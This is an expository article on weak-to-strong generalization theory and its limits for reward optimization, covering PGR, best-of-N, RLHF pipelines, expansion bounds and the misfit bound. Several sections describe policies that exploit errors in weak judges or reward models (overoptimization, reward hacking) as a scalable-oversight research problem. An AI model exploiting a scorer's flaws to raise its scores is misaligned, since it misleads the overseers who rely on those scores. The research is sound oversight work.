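# Weak-to-strong generalization theory and reward optimization

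## Two uses of a weak supervisor: labels to imitate and scores to maximize

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong machine learning model trained on a weaker model's answers becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers often see this result in experiments. It matters to AI safety because developers shape today's language models largely through human judgments of their output. Those judgments work well while people can tell good output from bad, but they become less reliable when the output is, say, a million lines of intricate code. The human judge is then the weaker party, and experiments with a weak and a strong model stand in for that situation.

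A weak supervisor is a less capable model or person whose judgments are used to train a more capable model, the strong student. The supervisor can give labels, which the student learns to reproduce, or scores, which the student learns to maximize. The theorems on weak-to-strong generalization are about labels, but much of the training they are meant to explain uses scores.

### Labels to imitate

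The finding takes its name from a 2023 experiment at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (that is, further trained) a small pretrained language model on true labels for some task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then used this model to label examples held out from its training, without correcting its mistakes. Labels like these, which may be wrong, are called pseudolabels. Finally, they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the pseudolabels alone.

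This may not work, because training pushes the student to copy the supervisor, including its errors, and a large enough model could presumably do so. It may still succeed because the student has already learned a good representation of the task in pretraining. On this view, the pseudolabels only need to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task requires, and flawed labels may be enough for that.

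To measure how well it works, Burns and colleagues trained one more model as a ceiling: the same large model, fine-tuned on true labels. The share of the performance gap recovered, usually shortened to PGR, is

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where each term is accuracy on test data with true labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling model 80%, and the student 72%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A student that merely equals its supervisor scores 0, and one that equals the ceiling scores 1. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, though only around a tenth when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

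PGR is a ratio, so it can take extreme values when its denominator, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, is small. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling 70.2% and the student 71.0%, PGR is 500% for a gain of one point. This happens in practice. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report values of 1537.5% and −1315.4% among their results in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. It helps to see the raw accuracies next to any PGR figure.

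Progress on PGR has been quick where the gap is wide. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents at Anthropic search for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning four earlier methods. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it gave no gain beyond noise. All three testbeds were binary classification, so the student only had to sort items it was given.

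That last feature is the one the theory leans on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give it a clean mathematical form. There is a fixed distribution P over inputs. Nature draws inputs x₁, …, xₙ from P, the weak model attaches its output to each, and the student picks, from the functions available to it, the one with the smallest average squared difference from those outputs. Training of this kind, on pseudolabels for inputs whose distribution the student doesn't influence, is fixed-label training. The distribution P comes back when it is time to judge the result. The average squared error between two functions f and g under P is

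E over x drawn from P of (f(x) − g(x))²,

which means: draw an input from P, take the difference between the two outputs, square it, and average over many draws. Taking g as the truth gives a model's error. Inputs that P rarely produces hardly count. Two functions can disagree wildly on them and still be very close by this measure, and as long as the model only ever meets inputs from P, there is no harm in that.

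### Scores to maximize

Describing the second use requires some terms from reinforcement learning. A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y. Because it can answer the same prompt in many ways, it defines a probability distribution over responses, written π(y | x) and called a policy. Each response has a true reward r\*(x, y), which measures the quality the developer actually wants, such as whether a proof is correct or how helpful a piece of advice is. The developer usually can't compute r\*, so uses a proxy reward r̂(x, y) instead. The proxy is often a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good a response is. A weak supervisor that provides the proxy rewards is called a weak scorer.

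A recent example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge graded each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Training did not use the true answers. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues regard using the previous generation of model to judge the next as a natural path for AI development.

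In the plain version of this training, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. This is overoptimization, in which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the term in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for optimizing a learned score past the point where it helps. Kenton and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second player criticizes each solution before the judge decides. The version with a critic reached 74.7% accuracy, recovering 45% of the "performance gap" between the best accuracy of the plain training (72.6%) and the accuracy of a policy rewarded by an automatic answer checker (77.3%). Unlike the gap in the labelling experiments, this one doesn't use the weak judge's own accuracy, so the 45% can't be compared with a PGR from Burns and colleagues.

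Best-of-N is the simpler of two common ways to maximize a score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as drawing N responses to the prompt from a starting policy, called the reference policy π_ref, scoring each with r̂, and returning the one with the highest score. This optimizes only by selecting among responses and leaves the model itself unchanged.

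Reinforcement learning does change the model. The policy produces responses, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the adjusted policy produces new responses, and so on for many steps. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the quantity to be maximized becomes

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

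with prompts x drawn from a fixed collection, responses y drawn from the policy π under training, and the KL term averaged over the same prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the second term: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each response, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the new policy's responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If every response the new policy produces is twenty times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the new policy can produce a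 response that the reference policy never would, the divergence is infinite. The number β sets the penalty per nat.

The formula ln N − (N − 1)/N gives the KL divergence for best-of-N, so there is no need to estimate it. The divergence is about 5.9 nats when choosing among 1,000 responses and only about 10 when choosing among 60,000, so an extensive search can produce a modest divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimization, and concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the two. A policy can also drift far in directions unrelated to the reward.

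### The pipeline that joins them

The two uses often occur in the same training process. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one of several components of the training that now follows pretraining. The best-known early version of RLHF is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). Hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings, then trained the policy to score well on it, with a KL penalty. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy had 175 billion, so scorers much smaller than the policy were already in use in 2022, although the judgments behind these scores were human.

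Put a weak supervisor in the labelers' place and the pipeline has three stages.

1. The weak supervisor looks at pairs of responses to the same prompt and gives, for each pair, a probability q that the first response is the better one.
2. A strong student, in the form of a reward model, learns to match those probabilities. It assigns each response a number. The difference between the two numbers, passed through the logistic function (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), is its own probability p that the first response is better, and training brings p towards q.
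3. A policy is the strong model in the last stage. Best-of-N or reinforcement learning pushes its responses towards high scores from the reward model.

The first stage doesn't train a strong model. The second is fixed-label training, because the weak supervisor labels all the pairs before the student sees any of them. In the third, the policy generates a response to each prompt, and the reward model takes the prompt and response together as input. The policy is the model being trained, so part of the reward model's input changes as training goes on.

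Real pipelines are a little less clear-cut. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy. Some of their own comparisons came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Over several rounds, the strong model therefore influences which pairs get labelled, though within a round the list is fixed before fitting starts. Other pipelines skip the second stage. In the DeepMind experiment, the weak judge scored the policy directly, without a strong reward model.

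Burns and colleagues worked on the first two stages but not the third, writing "We do not study the RL step". They took the accuracy of the reward model as the goal, which is a reasonable way to start on a hard problem. But their larger hope was that weak human supervision might yield superhuman reward models, which developers could then use to align superhuman models, and that depends on the third stage.

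### Average error and regret

Success in the third stage needs a different measure, called regret. If J(π) is the average true reward of the responses that a policy π produces, regret is J(π\*) − J(π), where π\* is some good policy chosen for comparison and π is the policy that the optimization produced. Huang and colleagues bound regret in terms of the reward model's average squared error, (r̂ − r\*)², on responses drawn from the reference policy. It is natural to measure the error on these responses because the ones used to fit a reward model typically come from the reference policy or a similar one.

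An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and, for a single prompt, the reward model is exactly right about all but one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses. The exceptions have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The best of the other responses have a true reward of 0.9. The average squared error under the reference policy is 0.001, which most people would find acceptable.

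Best-of-N selects a worthless response whenever at least one appears among the N draws. With N = 10 that happens about 1% of the time, and the selection probably helps overall because the scores are nearly always right. With N = 1,000 it happens 63% of the time, and with N = 5,000 more than 99% of the time. The regret at N = 5,000, against a policy that always gives a 0.9 response, is about 0.89, nearly all there was to gain. The reward model hasn't changed, and its average squared error under the reference policy is still 0.001. But under the distribution of responses that best-of-N returns, the error rises from 0.01 at N = 10 to 0.63 at N = 1,000 and 0.99 at N = 5,000.

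This example is deliberately extreme, because every error raises a score and the errors all occur at the top of the scale. Errors that lowered scores would do less damage, because the affected responses would not be selected. The damage depends on where the errors occur and how hard the policy searches for high scores, so it can't be predicted from the average error alone.

Developers train the reward model on responses from earlier policies, then use it on responses from the current one. Tang, Chen and He (2026) call this general problem reward shift in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Some evidence suggests that it also affects the choice of scorer. In a matched comparison on science questions, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced a better policy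 than a different kind of judge with 8 billion. It also finds that a judge's accuracy on fixed data doesn't exactly predict its usefulness as a reward. One possible explanation in that study is that larger judges of the same kind as the small one bunched their scores for the policy's responses near the limit of the scale, which made the responses hard to distinguish during training.

The theorems on weak-to-strong generalization guarantee that a student's average error will be low, or at least lower than its supervisor's, over some distribution of inputs. Training or selecting a policy for high scores changes which inputs the scorer evaluates. The open question is how much of the guarantee still holds after that change, and what further assumptions the rest would require.

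## Proofs from the structure of the data: correcting wrong labels and reaching unlabelled inputs

Any proof of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain why the strong student doesn't simply copy the weak supervisor's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases its explanation on the arrangement of the data. Inputs with wrong labels often lie close to many inputs with right ones. If the student treats close inputs alike, it can't reproduce a wrong label without also getting some correctly labelled inputs wrong, and training penalizes those errors.

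### The film-review example

The task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The weak supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. If the counts are equal, usually because neither word occurs, the rule gives no label. On a standard set of IMDb reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, it labels about 6%. It is right on 89.5% of the negative reviews it labels and on 67.1% of the positive ones.

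The rule makes systematic mistakes. For example, it always labels a negative review that calls a film "an incredible burden" as positive. Much of the older theory treats wrong labels as correct labels corrupted at random, so the errors average out over enough examples. The rule's errors don't average out, because it always gives the same text the same label.

Lang and colleagues trained two kinds of student on these pseudolabels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. It can fit the pseudolabels exactly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. In the experiment, its accuracy on the labelled reviews matched the rule's to the decimal. It classified every unlabelled review as negative, so its accuracy on the whole test set was only 50.1%. The same kind of classifier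 reaches 84.9% when trained on true labels.

The other student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It reached 81.8% accuracy on the whole test set, against 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. It was right on 95.5% of the negative reviews that the rule had labelled, six points better than the rule. It was also right on 85.8% of the negative and 74.9% of the positive unlabelled reviews, none of which it had seen in training.

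These numbers reflect two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the supervisor on inputs the supervisor labelled. In coverage expansion, the student does well on inputs the supervisor left unlabelled. "Coverage" here means label coverage, the share of inputs that get a label, and is unrelated to policy coverage in reinforcement learning.

Earlier error bounds for programmatic weak supervision, the practice of training on labels from simple rules like this one, couldn't account for either effect. Lang and colleagues work out a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues for a symmetric version of the film-review example, in which the supervisor has the same error rate α on both classes. The student's error is then at most

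P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T),

where P(S) is the share of inputs with a label and P(T) the share without. At 6% coverage the second term alone is 0.94, and a coin flip does better than that. On the labelled inputs, 4α(1 − α) is larger than α whenever α is below 3/4, so the bound can't show that the student improves on the supervisor.

### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

S is the set of inputs that the supervisor labels, and T is the set of the rest. The theorems apply to one true class at a time, so from here on S and T include only the inputs in a single true class, such as positive reviews. S divides into S_good, where the pseudolabel is right, and S_bad, where it is wrong. The supervisor's error rate α is the share of S that lies in S_bad. It may differ between classes, but it must be strictly between zero and one half in each.

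Each input x has a neighbourhood N(x), a set of inputs that count as close to it. Neighbourhoods are symmetric, so if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. For text, the neighbours of a review might be its fluent paraphrases, or all the reviews whose vectors lie within some distance of its own. The theorems hold for any such choice. Larger neighbourhoods make it easier for wrongly labelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours, but harder for a student to give all neighbours the same label.

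A student is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same label. This is a property of the trained student. The assumption about the data is expansion, which says that large sets have many neighbours. Take two sets of inputs, A and B. The distribution satisfies (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if, for every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B,

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

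The left side is the share of A that has a neighbour in U, and P(U | B) is the share of B that U takes up. With c = 0.5, for example, if a set contains 40% of B, more than 20% of A must have a neighbour in that set. Sets below the size limit q needn't expand at all.

Requiring expansion of every subset would be a far stronger assumption than the proofs need, and probably a false one. Some correctly labelled reviews presumably have no mislabelled neighbours. If the set of all such reviews is larger than q, expansion from S_good into S_bad fails for any positive c. But the proof of pseudolabel correction uses only one set, the correctly labelled inputs on which the trained student is both right and robust. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion only for sets generated by the student's hypothesis class, the collection of functions that training can choose from. Each function generates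 one such set, so the set of isolated reviews matters only if some function generates it. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT vectors can't be right on an arbitrary collection of reviews and wrong on all the rest.

This restriction also makes it possible to estimate expansion from a finite sample. The statistical error of the estimate depends on how complex the hypothesis class is, and a linear classifier is fairly simple. Checking every subset is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general.

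It also explains the bag-of-words student. Lang and colleagues prove that if any function in the hypothesis class matches the pseudolabels on all of S, the expansion condition fails. Consider a correctly labelled review with a mislabelled neighbour. Both have the same true class but different pseudolabels, so a student that copies both labels treats two neighbours differently and isn't robust at either. The reviews on which the copying student is right and robust are then exactly the ones with no mislabelled neighbours, and that set has nothing to expand into. (If the set is smaller than q, the definition doesn't apply to it, but such a student has too many non-robust points to qualify for the theorem anyway.)

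Giving the student a richer hypothesis class makes the labels easier to fit, which tightens the bounds, but it may also lower c, which loosens them. Lang and colleagues don't claim that either effect is larger in general, and in experiments the better choice of class varies from problem to problem.

### Theorem 4.1: correcting wrong labels

Let d be the share of S on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabels, and ρ the share of S on which it isn't robust. Theorem 4.1 bounds the student's true error:

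error on S ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + ρ · 2α/(1 − 2α).

The sets that the hypothesis class generates in S_good must satisfy (c, q)-expansion into S_bad, with q below ¾(1 − 2α). The inputs on which the student disagrees with the label or isn't robust must also make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of S.

The obvious bound, d + α, needs no assumptions, because the student can only be wrong where it disagrees with the label or where the label is wrong. In Theorem 4.1, expansion shrinks the α term and can make it negative. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of S, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels and is robust everywhere, and c is 0.9. The obvious bound is 0.40, and Theorem 4.1 gives 0.13, which is lower than the supervisor's own error. The theorem's last term raises the bound when the student is not robust everywhere. Its multiplier is about 0.67 when α is 0.2 and grows without limit as α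 approaches one half.

For a student that is robust everywhere, the proof is short. Let w be the share of S_good that the student gets right and v the share of S_bad that it gets right. Take a mislabelled input with a correctly labelled neighbour, and suppose the student gets the neighbour right. Because it is robust, it gives both inputs the same label. Because both belong to the same class, that label is right for both. The student has therefore corrected a wrong pseudolabel, and the only way to have copied it would have been to get the neighbour wrong too. Expansion gives the minimum number of mislabelled inputs to which this applies:

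v ≥ c · w.

The rest is bookkeeping. With two classes, the student disagrees with a right label when it is wrong and with a wrong label when it is right, so

d = (1 − α)(1 − w) + αv.

Its true error also has a part from S_good and a part from S_bad:

error = (1 − α)(1 − w) + α(1 − v).

Subtracting one line from the other gives error = d + α − 2αv. The theorem's limit on d guarantees that w is at least ¾, so v is at least ¾c. The error is therefore at most d + α(1 − 3c/2), which is the theorem's bound without its robustness term.

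The equation error = d + α − 2αv also shows that low disagreement alone doesn't imply low error. A perfect student would disagree with every wrong label and no right one, so its disagreement would be exactly α. A student with disagreement near zero has copied the supervisor, including its mistakes. The theorem works because expansion and robustness together make disagreement that low impossible. They force the student to disagree with some of the wrong labels, so if its total disagreement is small, it can disagree with few of the right ones.

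### Theorem 4.2: reaching unlabelled inputs

On T the student has no labels to fit, so its error there has to be tied to its behaviour on S. Theorem 4.2 does this with two expansion assumptions. Sets of unlabelled inputs that the student gets wrong must have neighbours in S_good, and sets that it gets right must have neighbours in S_bad. As before, only sets on which the student is robust count, and only those that its hypothesis class can generate. With ρ_T for the share of T on which the student isn't robust, the bound is

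error on T ≤ max( q, (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)) ) + ρ_T · (1 + α/(1 − 2α)).

The condition on the student is that d + ρ_T is less than c(1 − q − α).

Take a fully robust student again, and let u be the share of T that it gets wrong. Each mistake on an unlabelled input carries over to that input's neighbours. Where those neighbours have correct labels, the student disagrees with them. Each right answer carries over too, and where the neighbours have wrong labels, the student disagrees with those. Counting both gives

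d ≥ (1 − α) · c · u + α · c · (1 − u).

Solving for u gives the main term of the bound. This step relies on the assumption that α is below one half. Right labels then outnumber wrong ones, so a mistake on T forces more disagreement on S than a right answer does, and a student with low disagreement can't have made many mistakes on T. If the supervisor were wrong more often than right, the same reasoning would favour a student that was wrong.

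The bound includes q because a set of mistakes smaller than q may have no neighbours in S_good, and so might not affect d. The condition on d + ρ_T excludes students that are wrong on nearly all of T. The set of inputs they get right would be too small to expand, so the count above would fail.

The assumption about neighbours in S_bad, which requires unlabelled inputs to lie near wrong labels, can give a tighter bound. Without it, using only expansion into S_good, Lang and colleagues prove that the error is at most ρ_T + max(q, d/(c(1 − α))). This bound treats all of d as evidence of mistakes, although some disagreement comes from correcting wrong labels. With α = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 0.14, and leaving q and ρ_T aside, it is about 0.16, compared with 0.05 from Theorem 4.2.

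The co-training setting of Blum and Mitchell (1998) is an example of perfect expansion. Each input has two parts that are statistically independent within a class, and the supervisor uses only one part while the student uses only the other. If inputs count as neighbours when they share the student's part, every student is robust, c is 1 and q is 0. Theorem 4.2 and the sharper form of Theorem 4.1 then both reduce to Blum and Mitchell's formula, (d − α)/(1 − 2α). The student can't copy the supervisor's mistakes because it has no access to whatever triggers them. Real data rarely meet these conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on these theorems and traces expansion to overlap points, which are inputs that contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that the strong model can learn.

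Neither formula includes the fraction of the data that is labelled. A larger S gives each unlabelled input more possible labelled neighbours, which may raise c. But a supervisor that labels more inputs may also label them less accurately, which would raise α. Lang and colleagues leave the net effect to be measured.

### Students that are robust only on average

Both theorems, as stated so far, count a student as robust at a review only if no paraphrase changes its answer. This is a demanding condition for a neural network, and weak-to-strong generalization occurs in students that nobody has trained to meet it. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used expansion to analyse models that train on a previous model's predictions. Its theorem needs the same strict robustness and also assumes that every input has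 a label. Lang and colleagues show that adapting it directly, by counting each missing label as a mistake, requires labels for at least two thirds of the inputs, while the film-review rule covers 6%.

The relaxed version allows a student to change its answer on a small fraction η of a review's neighbours, and only most reviews have to meet this condition. If a randomly chosen review and a random neighbour of it get different labels with probability γ, then at most a fraction γ/η of reviews fail the condition. For example, if γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, at most 10% fail.

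In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger condition, called robust expansion. Each pair of neighbours forms a link, weighted by the probabilities of the two inputs. The links from a set U must still reach more than c · P(U | B) of A after any selection of them carrying up to a fraction η of their total weight is removed. This rules out sets that are well connected only through a few improbable paraphrases. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 keep the same form when robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion. A larger η makes the test easier for the student to pass but the expansion condition harder to satisfy.

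### Measuring expansion with paraphrases

Expansion is hard to estimate from a dataset alone, because a sample of reviews may contain no two that paraphrase each other. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours. They started from a mislabelled review, such as a negative one containing "an incredible burden". A paraphrase model rewrote it without either of the rule's two words ("a burden"), which gave an unlabelled neighbour. GPT-4 then rewrote that version to include the right word ("a horrible burden"), which gave a correctly labelled one. To keep the true class the same as far as possible, they filtered the results with a classifier trained on true labels.

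They estimated c for pseudolabel correction as the share of mislabelled reviews whose generated neighbour fell in the set that the student gets right, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews that fell in that set. They trained the SentenceBERT student five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and kept the smallest ratio. They used the remaining 20%, with pseudolabels rather than true labels, to decide when to stop training. The disagreement and error figures below are the worst of the five runs.

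| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion from S_good into S_bad, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels, d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error on S | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error on S | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Bound on the student's error on T | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error on T | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The bounds for S come from a tighter version of Theorem 4.1, which skips the step where w is replaced by ¾. For a fully robust student it is

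error on S ≤ (d − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

This gives 0.05 for the negative reviews, compared with about 0.09 from the simpler formula. Both give about 0.37 for the positive reviews. The bounds for T also come from a more general version, which allows different amounts of expansion into S_good and S_bad.

On the negative reviews, the bound of 0.05 is well below the supervisor's error of 0.11, and the student corrected most of the wrong labels. On the positive reviews, the bound is above the supervisor's error, and the worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. Lang and colleagues take this as a sign that the theory can be used to distinguish the two cases. That is a little generous, because a bound above the supervisor's error means only that success isn't guaranteed. Averaged over the five runs, the student was right on 69.1% of the positive reviews,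 against 67.1% for the rule, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so it is hard to say whether the student corrected any of the rule's errors there.

The bounds on T are weaker but still informative, given that the student trained on none of those reviews. The bound for the negative reviews is loose (0.37, against an actual error of 0.16), mostly because the measured expansion from T into S_good was only 0.16.

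None of the computed bounds is a guarantee, because Lang and colleagues left out the robustness terms. This omission could matter a lot for the negative reviews in T, because the proof implies that each percentage point of non-robust reviews would add roughly four points to the bound. The measured c is also only the smallest value among five trained students, while the theorem requires a value that holds across the hypothesis class. The samples are small too, since at these rates the rule mislabels roughly 100 to 200 test reviews in each class.

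Still, theory of this kind rarely tests its assumptions, and these could have failed. The theorem of Wei and colleagues, for example, requires the student's mistakes on S_bad to expand into S_good by more than α/(1 − α). For the positive reviews that threshold is 0.49 and the measured value was 0.32, so their theorem doesn't apply with paraphrases as neighbours. A more serious limitation for AI oversight is that both α and the paraphrase filter depend on true labels, so a developer who has only a weak supervisor couldn't run the same test.

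### What the theorems hold fixed

The proofs compare the student's disagreement with its supervisor to its true error, and the comparison depends on four things staying the same throughout.

1. **The input distribution.** One distribution over inputs defines α, c, d, the robustness terms and the final error. The student has no influence on it.
2. **The labelling function.** The supervisor is a fixed function of the input. A given input gets the same pseudolabel, or the same lack of one, whatever the student does.
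3. **The labelled set.** S consists of the inputs on which that function gives a label. The student neither chooses them nor adds to them.
4. **The training aim.** Training looks for a function in the hypothesis class that has low disagreement with the pseudolabels on S. It doesn't favour any label or any input because of a score attached to it.

The fourth item describes an aim, not a training procedure. The theorems apply to any student with low disagreement and enough robustness, but they don't show that training will produce one. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses training in a more specific model, where the student corrects wrong labels early, but training for too long can undo the correction.

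Work that brings these ideas closer to reinforcement learning has so far kept the supervision fixed. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses neighbourhoods to train reward models that grade each step in a chain of reasoning. In its robustness theorem, a step varies within its neighbourhood while its weak label stays fixed. Lang and colleagues name reward modelling as future work.

The list doesn't restrict where the supervisor's errors fall. They may be systematic, or even chosen by an opponent, as long as they make up less than half of the labelled inputs in each class. A bad placement, such as a cluster of mislabelled reviews with no correctly labelled neighbours, lowers c and weakens the bound, but the theorem still holds. Badly placed errors alone therefore can't explain a breakdown when a strong model searches for high scores. To cause one, the search would have to change one of the four fixed items, or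 destroy the expansion and robustness that the bounds rely on.

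## Proofs from disagreement: the misfit bound

The expansion theorems depend on how the data is arranged, because they require wrongly labelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours. Charikar and colleagues explain weak-to-strong generalization without this requirement. In their account, the student can't copy some of its supervisor's mistakes because no function it can learn reproduces them. The disagreement between student and supervisor that remains after training measures how much the student has improved on the supervisor.

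The proofs cover regression, where every output is a number, with a common kind of fine-tuning that trains only the last layer of a network. The pretrained part turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and fine-tuning chooses a function of that list, usually a linear one. Let V be the set of functions the student can learn this way, f\* the truth, and w the weak supervisor's function. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between f and g under the input distribution P. The trained student, s, is the function in V closest to w, as measured by d. The misfit is d(s, w), the trained student's average disagreement with its supervisor.

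Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues is

d(s, f\*) ≤ d(w, f\*) − d(s, w).

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The theorem assumes nothing about w, so the supervisor's mistakes may be systematic. It places three conditions on the student. V must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V, as is true of the linear functions of a representation. V must also contain the true function (realizability). Finally, training must find the exact minimizer over the whole distribution, not just over a sample.

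More disagreement worsens the bound on the student's error in the expansion theorems but improves it here. The two results are compatible because misfit includes only disagreement that training could not remove. The theorem doesn't apply to a student that disagrees with its labels because training stopped early or went wrong.

### The proof

The proof treats training as a projection: the student is the point of V nearest to the supervisor.

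1. For any function g in V, write g − w as (g − s) + (s − w). Squaring and averaging gives d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)]. This is ordinary algebra, but it only works if every average uses the same distribution P.
2. Training found the function in V closest to w, so d(w, g) is at least d(s, w). This is where exact minimization comes in. Subtracting d(s, w) from both sides of step 1 leaves d(s, g) + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0 for every g in V.
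3. Now let g be a small step from the student towards the truth, g = s + t(f\* − s), with t between 0 and 1. Realizability puts f\* in V, and convexity then puts g in V too. The inequality becomes t²·d(s, f\*) + 2t·E[(f\* − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. The first term disappears, so E[(f\* − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.
4. Set g = f\* in step 1. The last term is not negative, so d(w, f\*) ≥ d(s, f\*) + d(s, w), which is the theorem.

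The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle. Step 3 shows that the angle at the student is at least a right angle, so the result is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If V contains all linear functions of the representation, we can also step from the student directly away from the truth. The last term in step 1 is then exactly zero, so the gain equals the misfit.

Without convexity, the student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose there is one input, the truth is 0, the supervisor outputs 1, and the student can output only 0 or 1.9. A student trained to match the supervisor outputs 1.9, because it is slightly closer to 1. Its squared error is 3.61, compared with the supervisor's 1, even though it could have output the true value.

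### An example with two inputs

Suppose the first of two inputs has probability 0.9 and the second 0.1. The true values are (1, 3), and the weak supervisor gives (1.3, 3), so it is wrong only on the first input. The student can learn any multiple of (1, 3), which is a convex set that contains the true values.

The multiple closest to the supervisor is 1.15, so the student's outputs are (1.15, 3.45). The three quantities in the theorem are:

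- the supervisor's error, 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.081;
- the student's error, 0.9 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0405;
- the misfit, which also comes to 0.0405.

The student has halved the error, and the gain equals the misfit. But the guarantee covers only the average error, and on the second input the student is now off by 0.45, where the supervisor was exact. The student can only raise its output on both inputs or reduce it on both, so it has spread the supervisor's mistake from the common input to the rare one.

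The guarantee also covers only the distribution used in training. If both inputs had probability 0.5 when the student was used, its error would be 0.1125, larger than the supervisor's 0.045. Retraining under the new probabilities would restore the guarantee. The student would then learn 1.03 times (1, 3), with an error of 0.0045.

### Finite samples and truths the student can't represent

Real training uses n labelled inputs, and the truth seldom lies exactly in V. Let ε be the error of the best function in V, and let ŝ be the function that minimizes the average over the sample. If all outputs are bounded, Charikar and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

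d(ŝ, f\*) ≤ d(w, f\*) − d(ŝ, w) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼).

C measures the complexity of the functions available to the last layer, and the O notation omits constants. The fourth-root terms shrink slowly, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data. The √ε term can also be large, because one of its components is twice the square root of the product of ε and the supervisor's error. When ε is a quarter of the supervisor's error, that component alone equals the supervisor's error, so the bound shows an improvement only if the misfit is larger than the supervisor's error.

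*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) replaces the bound with an exact formula for a student that learns linear functions. The gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, and so filters out, minus ε. The misfit includes this part of the error, but it also includes true patterns that the supervisor got right and the student can't represent.

In one of their examples, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The student can only use u and z, so it learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1 regardless of the truth. If the truth is ½u + v, the student's error is 4.25, which is 1 higher than the supervisor's 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the student's error is 8.25, which is 3 lower than the supervisor's 11.25. A developer without true labels could not tell these two cases apart.

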